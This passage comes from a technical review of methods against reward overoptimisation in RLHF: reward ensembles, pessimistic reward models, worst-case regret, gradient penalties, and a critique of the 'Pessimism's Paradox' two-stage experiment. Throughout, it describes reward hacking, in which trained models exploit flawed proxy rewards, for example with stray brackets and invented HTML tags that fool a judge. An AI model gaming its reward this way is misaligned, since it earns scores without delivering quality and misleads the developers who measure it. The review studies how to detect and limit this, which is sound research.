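| 1 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | −1.64 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | −2.00 | −1.95 | 1.00 |

With the full discount, the developer can lower β as far as they like, and the results match those of a perfect proxy to two decimal places. The mild discount raises the peak true reward from 0.65 to about 0.81 and moves it from β = 0.7 to about 0.4, but true reward still collapses at lower β. To prevent the collapse, the discounted score must fall below 1, the score of the sound answer.

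The discount applies to anything unfamiliar, including good answers. Suppose a fourth answer is unusually thorough, with a true reward of 2, and the five models give it 5, 4, 2, 0 and −1. Their average matches the true reward, but the discounted score is −0.6, below that of the evasive answer. The trained model will almost never give this fourth answer, even though it is the best one available.

### Reward ensembles

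*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with ensembles of five reward models. It compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and most of the reward models had 44 million. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the training pairs. In some runs, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

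With best-of-n, scoring each response by the ensemble's lowest reward, or by its average reward discounted for variance, did not lead to overoptimisation, even at n = 12,500. Using the plain average did lead to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. Ensembles ended with about 30% more gold reward than single reward models on clean labels, and about 75% more on noisy ones.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with β = 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, twenty times as much, which significantly reduced gold reward. Being cautious about the reward therefore allowed a much smaller KL penalty, but some penalty was still needed.

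Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are limits or approximations of one formula. For reward models that give an answer the scores r₁, r₂ and so on, the pessimistic reward is

−β · log( average of exp(−rᵢ/β) ).

This is close to the average score when β is large and approaches the lowest score as β approaches zero. In between, its first two terms are the average minus the variance divided by 2β, so subtracting half the variance corresponds to β = 1.

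The formula links the two kinds of conservatism because it discounts the reward more as the tie to the reference loosens. With this reward, the tilted policy multiplies the reference probability by the harmonic mean of the factors exp(rᵢ/β). With five models, that mean is at most five times the factor from the lowest score. The lowest score for the fabricated answer is 0, so its odds against the evasive answer can grow at most fivefold, however small β is.

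This works only if at least one model gives the bad answer a low score. In the experiment by Coste and colleagues, the five models differed only in the random starting values of their output layer and the order of their training data. The gold model supplied the labels and the added noise was random, so the labels contained no systematic mistake that all five models could learn.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference labels for two of their three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the largest reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet when two reward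 models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, especially at low β.

Reward models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same responses, so ensembles that varied the pretraining seed worked better than the kind Coste's team used, which needed less compute. Both kinds beat a single model. The researchers also had to deal with the fact that Bradley–Terry rewards have no fixed zero point. If each model adds its own constant to every score for a prompt, the lowest score across the ensemble is meaningless. They therefore added a small term to the training loss that pulled the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero.

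Even in the more varied ensembles, the reward models shared errors. Training for factual consistency produced summaries that were too short, while training for summary quality produced summaries that were too long. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused a few stock formats. Monteiro Paes and colleagues later proved that, as the ensemble grows, the policy trained on the average of unbiased reward models converges to the one trained on the true reward, but if the models share a bias, it converges to the policy for the biased reward. In the medical example, if all five models gave the fabricated answer a score of 3, the variance would be zero and all three rules would return 3.

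### A reward model trained to be pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, look for overrated answers directly. They start with an ordinary reward model and fine-tune it in rounds. In each round, best-of-n uses the current reward model to pick high-scoring answers. Fine-tuning then lowers the scores of those answers relative to the reference policy's, while keeping the reward model accurate on the preference pairs. The quantity to minimise is

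E[r(best-of-n answer)] − E[r(reference answer)] + w · (prediction loss on the preference pairs).

An answer keeps a high score only if lowering that score would contradict the preference data. A larger weight w makes the reward model less pessimistic.

They then ran PPO on Reddit summarization with 1-billion-parameter models, with and without a KL penalty. They measured win rates against human-written summaries, using a larger language model as the judge.

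| Reward model | Win rate, KL penalty | KL (nats) | Win rate, no penalty | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, training failed badly with the ordinary reward model but not with the pessimistic one. Xu and colleagues conclude that regularisation is unnecessary once the reward is pessimistic, and that a KL penalty wrongly excludes good policies far from the reference. The result at 114 nats shows that a model can diverge far from the reference without being bad. But the gain over the usual method was only 0.6 percentage points, so on this task the pessimistic reward replaced the KL penalty without clearly improving on it.

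The gap was wider on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone. The method scored 98.3%, compared with 95.0% for DPO and 91.8% for PPO with a KL penalty. But the only measure was how positive the text was, which would not detect a loss of coherence or variety. Ziegler's team had used the KL penalty partly to preserve both.

The theoretical guarantee is also narrower than the experiment. It covers best-of-n policies and assumes that the reward model is flexible enough to represent the true reward. Xu and colleagues used n = 64 in fine-tuning, which keeps such a policy within 3.2 nats of the model that generates the answers. PPO went far beyond that range, where the guarantee doesn't ensure that the scores are still pessimistic.

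### Worst-case regret

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) call the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a faulty proxy reward without correcting that reward. They also think the standard alternative, optimising for the worst plausible reward, is too cautious.

Both approaches begin with a set of plausible rewards. Wang and colleagues define theirs with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. In their training method, this reduces to requiring that, for each prompt, the sum of the absolute errors in the proxy's scores over all possible answers not exceed a budget δ.

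Worst-case reward optimisation chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward over a set of plausible reward functions is highest. Wang and colleagues instead minimise the largest regret, which is the gap in expected reward between the chosen policy and the best policy for the same plausible reward function.

| Probability of A | Lowest expected reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.5 | 1.5 |
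| 75% | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| 100% | −1 | 1 |

Optimising the worst-case reward leads to an even split, as if the proxy had scored the answers equally. Minimising regret gives A 75%. The worst-case method counts any possible fall in reward against a policy, even if no other policy would have done better, whereas regret counts only what a different choice could have gained. Wang and colleagues prove that when the proxy ranks every answer correctly, even if its scores are the wrong size, minimising regret earns at least as much true reward as the worst-case method with the same δ.

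That condition fails in the medical example, and so does the method in its exact form. The exact solution never gives the top-scoring answer less probability than any other, so the fabricated answer would get at least a third of the probability. True reward could not exceed −0.33 at any δ, compared with 0.40 for the reference policy. The exact solution also does not depend on the reference policy. As δ grows, it approaches equal probability for every possible answer, and most of the strings a language model can produce are gibberish.

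The practical version avoids this by starting from an existing model and changing it gradually. For each prompt, it samples 16 answers and adds a bonus to their proxy rewards. The bonus is largest for answers with a high score and a low current probability, which discourages the model from concentrating on a single answer. The objective no longer includes a KL term, but the best-performing version still uses the KL divergence from the initial model to set δ, which controls how cautiously to treat the reward. It raises δ as the divergence grows, on the assumption that the proxy becomes less reliable with distance.

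The researchers trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on conversational prompts and used a separate reward model as the gold standard. The table gives the highest average gain in gold reward over five runs.

| Method | Peak gain in gold reward | KL at the peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, δ rising with KL | 1.43 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27.2 |
| Ensemble, average minus variance | 1.00 | 36.2 |
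| Ensemble, average | 0.94 | 33.3 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 33.3 |

The worst-case reward method did poorly with the same δ as the regret method, which supports the claim that it is too cautious. The table is weaker evidence on the other points. No run used a KL penalty, so the experiment did not compare the regret method with the penalty it is supposed to replace. The ensembles' low scores may reflect weaker members, since they combined five small reward models while the other methods used a proxy with 184 million parameters.

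### Steering training towards flat regions

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the proxy reward unchanged and change where training settles. They argue that hacked answers often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward. For example, a judge might give a wrong answer full marks because of odd formatting, but low marks if that formatting is removed.

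They assume that true reward changes gradually between similar answers. Suppose two near-identical answers differ in true reward by at most 0.5, so that people would prefer the better one at most 62% of the time. If the two answers' proxy rewards differ by 3, the reward model predicts that people would prefer one of them 95% of the time, which must be wrong. The proxy is therefore inaccurate for a policy whose answers include many such pairs. These pairs should be rare if small changes to the policy's parameters barely alter its expected proxy reward.

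To find these flat regions, Ackermann and colleagues penalise the gradient, which measures how steeply expected proxy reward changes as the parameters change. Training maximises

E[proxy reward] − γ · ‖gradient of E[proxy reward]‖².

The correction comes from the difference between two gradients computed on the same answers, one before and one after moving the parameters a tiny step along the first gradient. In one set of runs, this raised the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase next to the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers.

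They compared the method with a KL penalty, using win rate against reference answers for general instructions and accuracy for school mathematics problems.

| Task and source of reward | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| | 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| | 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
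| Mathematics, fixed rules | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Mathematics, language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The value of the KL penalty depended heavily on the reward. When fixed rules checked the answers, the penalty didn't help, and it lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points. When a language model judged the answers, the larger model's score fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% after training without a penalty, and the KL penalty prevented this collapse. In the smaller model's unpenalised runs, the researchers saw answers full of stray brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge wrongly rewarded.

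The gradient penalty did best in every row, but some comparisons are fairer than others. On instructions, the researchers tuned both β and γ. When they repeated the whole process three times with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gradient penalty came out ahead each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. On mathematics they tuned neither, and they report trying a second learning rate for the gradient penalty but not for the KL penalty.

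The theory also covers only one kind of error. Ackermann and colleagues warn that a proxy could have maxima that are flat but wrong, though they did not observe any. A reward model that favours long answers in almost any wording would seem to have such a maximum, and Eisenstein's team found this preference in every member of their ensembles. Neither disagreement among the members nor steepness would reveal the error. A KL penalty would still limit the damage, because it does not depend on detecting the error.

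### A strength to set for each method

All these methods have a setting that plays much the same part as β.

| Method | What sets the caution | Value used |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with variance discount | Multiple of the variance subtracted | 0.5 (Coste and colleagues) |
| Ensemble with lowest score | Number and variety of reward models | 5 models |
| Pessimistic reward model | Weight w on fitting the data (lower is more cautious) | 10 |
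| Worst-case regret | Rate at which δ rises with KL | 10 |
| Gradient penalty | γ | 0.001 to 0.1, depending on the task |

The lowest-score rule has no coefficient to tune, which Coste and colleagues count as an advantage, but adding models makes the rule more cautious. If the models' errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of 5 scores is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 25 is 2.0 below.

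As with β, the win rate rises and then falls as the gradient penalty's weight, γ, increases. In single runs on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter model, it was 48.7% at γ = 0.0003, 58.4% at 0.001, 55.5% at 0.003 and 47.6% at 0.01. Ackermann and colleagues elsewhere report a win rate of 62.2% for the same model and task with a tuned KL penalty. The two sets of runs may not be comparable, but a badly chosen γ can lower the win rate by more than the method raises it.

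Combining a pessimistic reward with a KL penalty can also make training too cautious. Adding a KL penalty to Xu and colleagues' pessimistic reward lowered the win rate from 40.8% to 36.0%. Coste's PPO runs with ensembles, however, needed a little of both kinds of caution. A developer who uses both therefore has to choose two settings, and the best value of each depends on the other.

Choosing the settings still requires a trusted measure of quality. Wang and colleagues, for example, tuned theirs on held-out prompts with a stronger reward model. Discounts based on uncertainty also assume that the measured uncertainty is an upper bound on the reward's error, as Singha (2026) states in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*. Singha's tests used simple grid worlds and simulated robots. For language models, the errors that ensemble members share are direct evidence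 against the assumption.

### Does a better reward make the tie needless?

The claim holds for a perfect proxy, where true reward keeps rising as β falls to zero. The experiments suggest that less protection is needed as the proxy improves. Wang and colleagues repeated their comparison with three proxies, which agreed with the gold model on 73.6%, 85.7% and 95.2% of held-out pairs. With the best proxy, the methods gave similar results and had little left to correct. The mathematics results with fixed rules suggest the same pattern.

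The claim is less well supported when the proxy is merely better. These runs still had other restraints after the KL penalty was removed. PPO and GRPO clip each update, and Ackermann and colleagues stopped their instruction-following runs early. Wang and colleagues trained for only 300 updates and reported each method's peak, which a developer can find only by measuring true quality during training. They also acknowledge that with every method they compared, including their own, the model can get worse after drifting too far from the initial model. Training therefore still needs a way to stop the drift, either a penalty or a person monitoring the gold reward.

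Xu and colleagues' summarization experiment is the strongest evidence for dropping the KL penalty, because the model trained on the pessimistic reward still performed well at a KL divergence of 114 nats from the reference policy. But this was one task with a 1-billion-parameter model, and the ordinary reward with an ordinary KL penalty did almost as well. Coste and colleagues' more modest result, a 20-fold reduction in β, fits the rest of the evidence better.

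A better reward also does not prevent the collapse onto a single answer that Korbak and colleagues described. Discounting doubtful scores only changes which answer the model collapses onto, so keeping several good answers in use still requires tying the model to the reference policy or rewarding variety directly.

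## Whether cautious preference training makes later hacking worse

Many developers train on preferences in two stages. The offline stage uses DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs, and the online stage then uses reinforcement learning on answers the model generates during training. A large β in the offline stage seems like a sensible precaution, because the model then starts the online stage close to its reference policy, where the reward model is most reliable.

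In *Pessimism's Paradox* (June 2026), Subramanyam Sahoo and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. The models they had tied most tightly to the reference policy offline showed the most reward hacking online, so they argued that the field needs calibrated rather than maximum conservatism.

This reverses the usual trade-off, in which a larger β makes the model less faithful to the preferences but reduces hacking. Recent work on single-stage training still shows that trade-off. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a heavier KL penalty suppressed hacking on coding tasks but kept accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's. If Sahoo's team is right, a large β in offline training makes the model learn less from the preferences and hack more later.

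### The two-stage experiment

Sahoo and colleagues used DPO to train three copies of Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, at β = 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. They derived these values from percentiles of the log-probability ratios in their data. All three are large by ordinary standards, since the usual default for DPO is 0.1 and *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) compares runs at values from 0.01 to 0.5. Even the copy that Sahoo and colleagues call "low β" is fairly tightly tied to the reference policy.

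Each copy then went through online training on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Three reward models scored the answers, each with 1.7 billion parameters and trained on a different random resample of the preference data. The average of their scores was the proxy reward, and the standard deviation measured how much the models disagreed. The true reward was the share of problems for which the final answer exactly matched the solution. Each online run used a frozen version of its own starting DPO copy as the reference policy.

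The main measure is the Goodhart gap, the amount by which the proxy reward exceeds the true reward at a given step of online training. Sahoo and colleagues sum the gap over the whole run to get the area under the gap curve, which they treat as the total damage from hacking.

| Offline β | Area under the gap curve | Average disagreement | Start of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 | Latest |
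| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 | In between |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 | Earliest |

The area is nearly five times as large at the highest β as at the lowest, but this isn't an important result because the area doesn't measure what it is supposed to.

### What the gap measures

The plotted gap is negative for most of the training and at times swings to about −3 million. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so simply subtracting it from a reward score could not give such a number. The calculation most likely divides by the accuracy at the start of online training, which was probably close to zero. Suppose the starting accuracy was exactly zero and the code replaced it with one hundred-millionth to avoid dividing by zero. A rise of 3 percentage points in accuracy would then appear as a gap of −3 million, so the largest swings would reflect improvements in accuracy.

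A starting accuracy near zero would be strange, because Qwen3-14B is normally good at school mathematics. It would suggest that the checker could not extract the model's answers, perhaps because they ran past the length limit or put the final number in an unexpected format. In that case, the "true reward" would partly measure formatting.

An ordinary sum over such a curve would be hugely negative. The published areas are all positive, so they presumably include only the stretches where the gap is above zero. Noise inflates such an area, because a gap that fluctuates around zero still adds to it half the time. Dividing by the starting accuracy makes this worse when that accuracy is low. A fall of one percentage point counts as 0.1 for a model that starts at 10%, but as 0.5 for one that starts at 2%.

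The measure of when hacking begins has a similar problem. Sahoo and colleagues set the threshold at the 75th percentile of the positive gaps, so about a quarter of those gaps count as hacking whatever the model does.

Measuring the gap from the start of online training could also favour a loose offline tie for a reason unrelated to safety. A model trained offline at a low β has already collected much of the available proxy reward, and perhaps done some of its hacking, before the measurement begins. In the medical example, if one model starts at β = 2 and another at β = 0.5, and online training brings both to the policy for β = 0.25, both end with a proxy reward of 2.75 and a true reward of −1.64. But the gap has grown by 4.37 for the first model and by only 3.88 for the second, so the model with the more cautious start looks more vulnerable.

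### Three points and a fitted curve

Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation between β and the area, with a p-value of 0.0000. That p-value is wrong because the correlation is based on only three models. Three values can fall in six possible orders, so a perfect increasing order arises by chance one time in six. The standard formula for the p-value is meant for larger samples and returns zero whenever the correlation is perfect. The researchers also report perfect correlations for entropy, disagreement and distance from the reward models' training data, but these come from the same three models and add little independent support.

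The table gives one area per β and no standard error, though Sahoo's team recommend that other researchers report a standard error over at least three random seeds. Without one, we can't tell whether the difference between 31.1 and 43.0 is larger than the difference between two runs at the same β.

They then fit the curve

area(β) = a · β^b + c.

The curve passes exactly through all three points, with a ≈ 12.5, b ≈ 2.56 and c ≈ 30.5. The researchers acknowledge that this is not evidence for the curve's shape, because a curve with three free parameters can usually fit three points exactly.

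The curve cannot hold far outside the tested range. It predicts an area of about 4,600 at β = 10 and keeps rising without limit. But DPO at a very large β leaves the model almost unchanged, so the area must level off at the value that online training would produce if it started from the reference policy.

The recommended strength, β* = 1.082, comes from this curve. Sahoo and colleagues define β* as the level that balances alignment fidelity against hacking vulnerability, but their rule for computing it doesn't include fidelity. The rule is to take the first β at which the fitted area exceeds 1.5 times a baseline, which they describe as the area at the lowest β. If that means the lowest β they tested, the rule gives about 1.11. Using the lowest β in their search grid, 0.031, gives 1.08 instead, which is close to the published figure.

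β* depends heavily on the choice of 1.5 as the factor. With the same baseline, a factor of 1.25 gives 0.82 and a factor of 2 gives 1.42. The rule gives the largest β whose damage someone is willing to tolerate. Since the fitted damage only rises with β, a developer who cared about nothing else would choose the smallest β available. An intermediate β could be optimal only if lowering β also did some harm, which the experiment did not measure. The result would also change little in practice, because most developers already use a β far below 1.082.

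### The entropy explanation

*Pessimism's Paradox* explains the result in three steps. DPO with a large β lowers the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible answers. The model's answers then become less varied and concentrate in a narrow region. The reward models disagree more in that region, and online training exploits their disagreement.

The derivation offered in support of the first step contradicts the claim. In its final result, the derivative of entropy with respect to β is never negative, so entropy rises or stays the same as β increases. The accompanying remark nevertheless concludes that a larger β reduces entropy.

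The derivation also leaves out the reference policy's contribution to entropy. With that term restored, the tilted policy's entropy H changes at the rate

dH/dβ = (1/β²) · [ Cov(r, log π_ref) + Var(r)/β ],

where r is the reward that DPO fits and both averages are under the tilted policy. The variance term always pushes entropy up as β rises. The covariance can push the other way if people prefer answers that the reference policy rarely gives.

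Both cases appear in the earlier example with two answers, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0. When the reference policy gives A half the time, raising β from 0.2 to 10 raises entropy from 0.04 to 0.69 nats. When it gives A only 1% of the time, the same change lowers entropy from 0.67 to 0.06 nats. So entropy can be low when β is large, but only on some prompts, and there is no general theorem that it must be.

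The measurements do not show much compression either. All three DPO models had an entropy of about 0.81 to 0.82, with slightly lower values at higher β. During online training, entropy fell by about 0.004 in the low-β model and rose by about 0.0025 in the high-β model. Differences this small seem unlikely to explain a nearly fivefold increase in damage. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) reports the opposite pattern in other models, with less varied answers at lower β.

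The evidence for the second and third steps is also weak. In their conclusion, Sahoo and colleagues write that low entropy pushes answers out of the reward models' training distribution. But in their measurements, the high-β model's answers are slightly closer to that distribution, with a cosine distance (a measure of how different two texts' numerical representations are) of 0.163 compared with 0.175 at low β. In the abstract, they acknowledge this and rely on disagreement alone. But disagreement grew by only 3% between the middle and highest β, while the area more than tripled. The table also averages disagreement over online training, so hacking could have caused the disagreement rather than resulted from it.

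Answer length could affect all of these measurements. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* found that DPO models write longer answers as β falls. Length can change a reward model's score, the distance between texts and the chance that an answer is cut off before the final number.

### What theory predicts for two stages

The tilted-policy formula makes a prediction about two-stage training that does not depend on entropy. Suppose each stage reaches its exact optimum, and the online stage uses the offline model as its reference. The final policy is then proportional to

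π_ref(y) · exp( r_off(y)/β_off + r_on(y)/β_on ),

where r_off is the reward that DPO fits implicitly and r_on is the proxy reward used online. If the two rewards are the same, the stages combine into one, with a single strength given by

1/β_total = 1/β_off + 1/β_on.

A larger offline β then always leaves the final model closer to the original reference policy, which gives the usual trade-off.

The prediction can reverse if the offline reward is more accurate than the online one. In the medical example, suppose DPO learns the correct rewards from the preference pairs, including −2 for the fabricated answer, while the online proxy still gives that answer a reward of 3. The table shows the final true reward with an online β of 0.25.

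| Offline β | Both stages overrate the fabricated answer | Only the online stage does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | −2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.000 | −1.95 | 0.19 |
| 2.379 | −1.83 | −1.03 |

In the last column, the model trained at β = 0.310 has learned to avoid the fabricated answer so strongly that training on the faulty proxy doesn't reverse it. The model trained at β = 2.379 has learned too little from the good data to prevent the proxy from steering it towards that answer. This matches the pattern in *Pessimism's Paradox* and doesn't require a change in entropy. It is also close to one of Sahoo and colleagues' explanations, that the offline and online stages optimise different measures of quality.

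It is unclear whether their experiment meets the condition. The DPO policy and the reward models learned from the same preference data, so they probably share many errors. But the policy, with 14 billion parameters, may have learned more from that data than reward models with 1.7 billion could.

Sahoo and colleagues also made the weight of the online KL penalty depend on the offline β, so the results cannot separate the effect of a cautious start from that of a different online penalty. The heavier online penalty in the high-β run should have reduced hacking, and so hidden part of the paradox rather than created it, if β had its usual effect, but the experiment calls that effect into question. A heavier penalty can also hold back gains in accuracy, which by itself widens the gap between proxy and true reward.

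### Starting points that leave little to learn

Other research supports a weaker claim, that earlier training can limit what reinforcement learning achieves. In *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta reported that supervised fine-tuning and DPO can over-constrain a model and restrict its exploration during online reinforcement learning. Meta therefore removed more than half of its fine-tuning data, the part it judged easy, but it gave no figures for the effect of DPO alone.

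Most of the measurements concern supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters. Models trained eight times on the same demonstrations did better before reinforcement learning than models trained on them twice, but worse after it. In one set of experiments, the score before reinforcement learning explained only 43% of the variation in the score afterwards.

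Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, examined why. They fine-tuned copies of two coding models for different lengths of time, then trained each copy with the same reinforcement learning, using automatic tests as the reward. The table shows the highest pass@10 during reinforcement learning, averaged over three seeds. Pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts solves a problem.

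| Passes through the demonstrations | Qwen, 3 billion: entropy before (nats) | Qwen: accuracy before | Qwen: best pass@10 | DeepSeek, 6.7 billion: best pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 0.806 | 0.861 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 0.750 | 0.891 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 0.608 | 0.881 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 0.481 | 0.888 |

Their explanation is that GRPO, which compares answers to the same problem, learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong. If each of g answers is right with probability p, a group is useless with probability

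(1 − p)^g + p^g.

At the longest-trained Qwen model's initial accuracy of 18.7%, all eight answers in a group are wrong 19% of the time. Early in one run, that model's accuracy fell to 2%, which made 85% of groups useless for training, and learning nearly stopped. DeepSeek started with an accuracy of at least 35% and never came close to this point, which explains why longer fine-tuning did it no harm.

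Low entropy was a warning sign in these experiments, but raising it did not help. When Aphale and Liu restored the longest-trained Qwen model's entropy with label smoothing, which spreads some probability evenly over all tokens, its best pass@10 fell to 0.214. The benefit evidently comes from variety among plausible answers, which random tokens do not supply. The damage looks smaller when the models are allowed many more answers per problem. By that measure, the shortest- and longest-trained Qwen models scored 0.597 and 0.553 at the end of reinforcement learning.

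Two other studies report the same kind of harm. The 3-billion-parameter model in *SignalReasoner* (2026) learned more from reinforcement learning when it started from an intermediate fine-tuning checkpoint than from the final one. In *POPE* (2026), fine-tuning on worked solutions caused a lasting collapse in entropy, and the model then solved fewer hard problems. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues found in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that models remained easier to train on new tasks after reinforcement learning with methods that maintain entropy.

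This evidence doesn't show that a large β is harmful, because over-training moves a model away from where it started, while a large β keeps it close. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, compared a model that had seen its demonstrations twice with one that had seen them 32 times. The second model had lower entropy (0.024, compared with 0.184 for the first), gained less from reinforcement learning, and was much further from the original model. Moving its parameters part of the way back and resetting the neurons most responsible for its overconfidence restored much of its ability to learn. A DPO model trained with a large β is already close to its reference, so by this account it should be a good starting point for reinforcement learning.

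*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives more direct evidence for restraint. Its method limits how far the model drifts during fine-tuning. The restrained models improved slowly at the start of reinforcement learning, but they kept a higher entropy and performed better by the end. DPO need not hurt later reinforcement learning either. In *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, DPO followed by reinforcement learning worked better than reinforcement learning straight after supervised fine-tuning.

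One result suggests that Sahoo and colleagues' claim could still be true, even though the entropies they report are nearly equal. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) compared fine-tuning models that act in an environment on their actions alone with fine-tuning them on their observations as well. The two 4-billion-parameter models began reinforcement learning with similar reward and entropy, but the one also trained on observations finished with a higher reward. Models that start with similar entropy can therefore still differ in ways that affect later training. If the paradox is real, its cause is probably not the one proposed.

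Related problems arise in reinforcement learning outside language models. *Behavior-Adaptive Q-Learning* (2025) describes how conservative offline methods can restrict an agent so much that it fails to explore and improve later. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, attribute poor online results to inaccurate value estimates for unfamiliar actions. In a position paper, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that offline training should aim for policies that can still improve with more interaction.

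Almost all of this evidence is about how much a model improves, whereas the paradox is about hacking. A model that improves little won't necessarily hack more, because if reinforcement learning can hardly change it, it may also be slow to exploit a faulty reward.

### A closer test of the starting policy

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured hacking from different starting points. They ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter model, collecting new preferences and training a new reward model each round. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the preferences and the true reward. The KL penalty was β = 0.0001 throughout, and most conditions had eight seeds.

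In each round, the policy started from one of three places: the original fine-tuned model, the policy from the previous round, or a point between the previous round's starting and final policies. Returning to the original model was the most robust. Policies that continued from the previous round lost entropy and could not recover from earlier overoptimisation, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Policies with the intermediate start improved steadily, but the worst runs did not recover.

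Here, starting closest to the reference policy led to the least hacking, the opposite of what *Pessimism's Paradox* reports. The comparison is not decisive, because the more distant policies had already exploited earlier reward models, and DPO on good preference data may move a model in a better direction. Wolf and colleagues also note that returning to the original model each time limits how much the policy can gain. But their design, with a fixed online penalty and several seeds, is a good basis for a proper test.

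### An experiment that could settle the question

Such a test would vary the offline β and hold the online stage constant. Eight values spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 3 would cover both the settings developers use and the ones Sahoo's team tried. With eight values, a perfect increasing order would arise by chance only once in 40,320 times. A ninth group should skip DPO and start online training from the reference policy, since DPO with a very large β would leave the model close to that policy anyway. If the paradox holds even at this extreme, the ninth group should hack the most.

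Eight seeds for each start would make 72 online runs, which would take a lot of compute with 14 billion parameters but is manageable with one billion. The seeds should vary in the DPO training and the reward model training as well as in the online stage. These runs all need the same online β. A smaller set should repeat the comparison at a few other online values to show whether the DPO β and the online β interact.

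The main outcome should be accuracy, reported as the highest and final values for each run without dividing by the starting value. The researchers would first need to confirm that the checker reads the starting models' answers correctly. They should also record answer length and the KL divergence from the original reference policy. The divergence would help show whether a model does worse only because it has moved further from that policy or does worse even at the same distance, which are different problems.

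Two additions to the experiment would test the explanations. Stopping DPO at different points would produce models with the same β but different entropies, which would show whether entropy matters independently of β. Flipping a quarter of the labels for the online reward models, while leaving the DPO data clean, would make the offline reward better than the online one. If the paradox appeared only then, the danger would come from learning too little from good preferences before training on a bad reward, and a developer could improve the online reward models as well as lower β.

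## How to set the strength in practice

Developers have to find the best β for a new model by measurement. No formula gives it, because it depends on where the proxy reward is wrong, which they don't know in advance. They first pick a judge of true reward that plays no part in training, then plot how true reward changes as the tie to the reference policy loosens. They choose a point on that curve and keep checking during training that the model is still near it.

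### Picking a judge

The judge can be a group of people, a stronger reward model or a program that checks answers, as long as its errors differ from the proxy's. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured one source of shared errors. They trained small language models and small reward models from three open families, Qwen, Llama and OLMo, and compared the reward models' scores with a gold reward averaged over two 8-billion-parameter reward models. Reward models overrated answers from their own family by 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations more than reward models from other families did. Further training against a same-family reward model did not detectably increase this bias. The bias therefore matters more when a developer compares models from different families than when they compare settings of β for one model.

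For the final comparisons, the researchers used two more judges, from a fourth family, and showed them each pair of answers in both orders. Using both orders was necessary because, for about 15% of pairs, a judge chose the same position both times, regardless of which answer was there.

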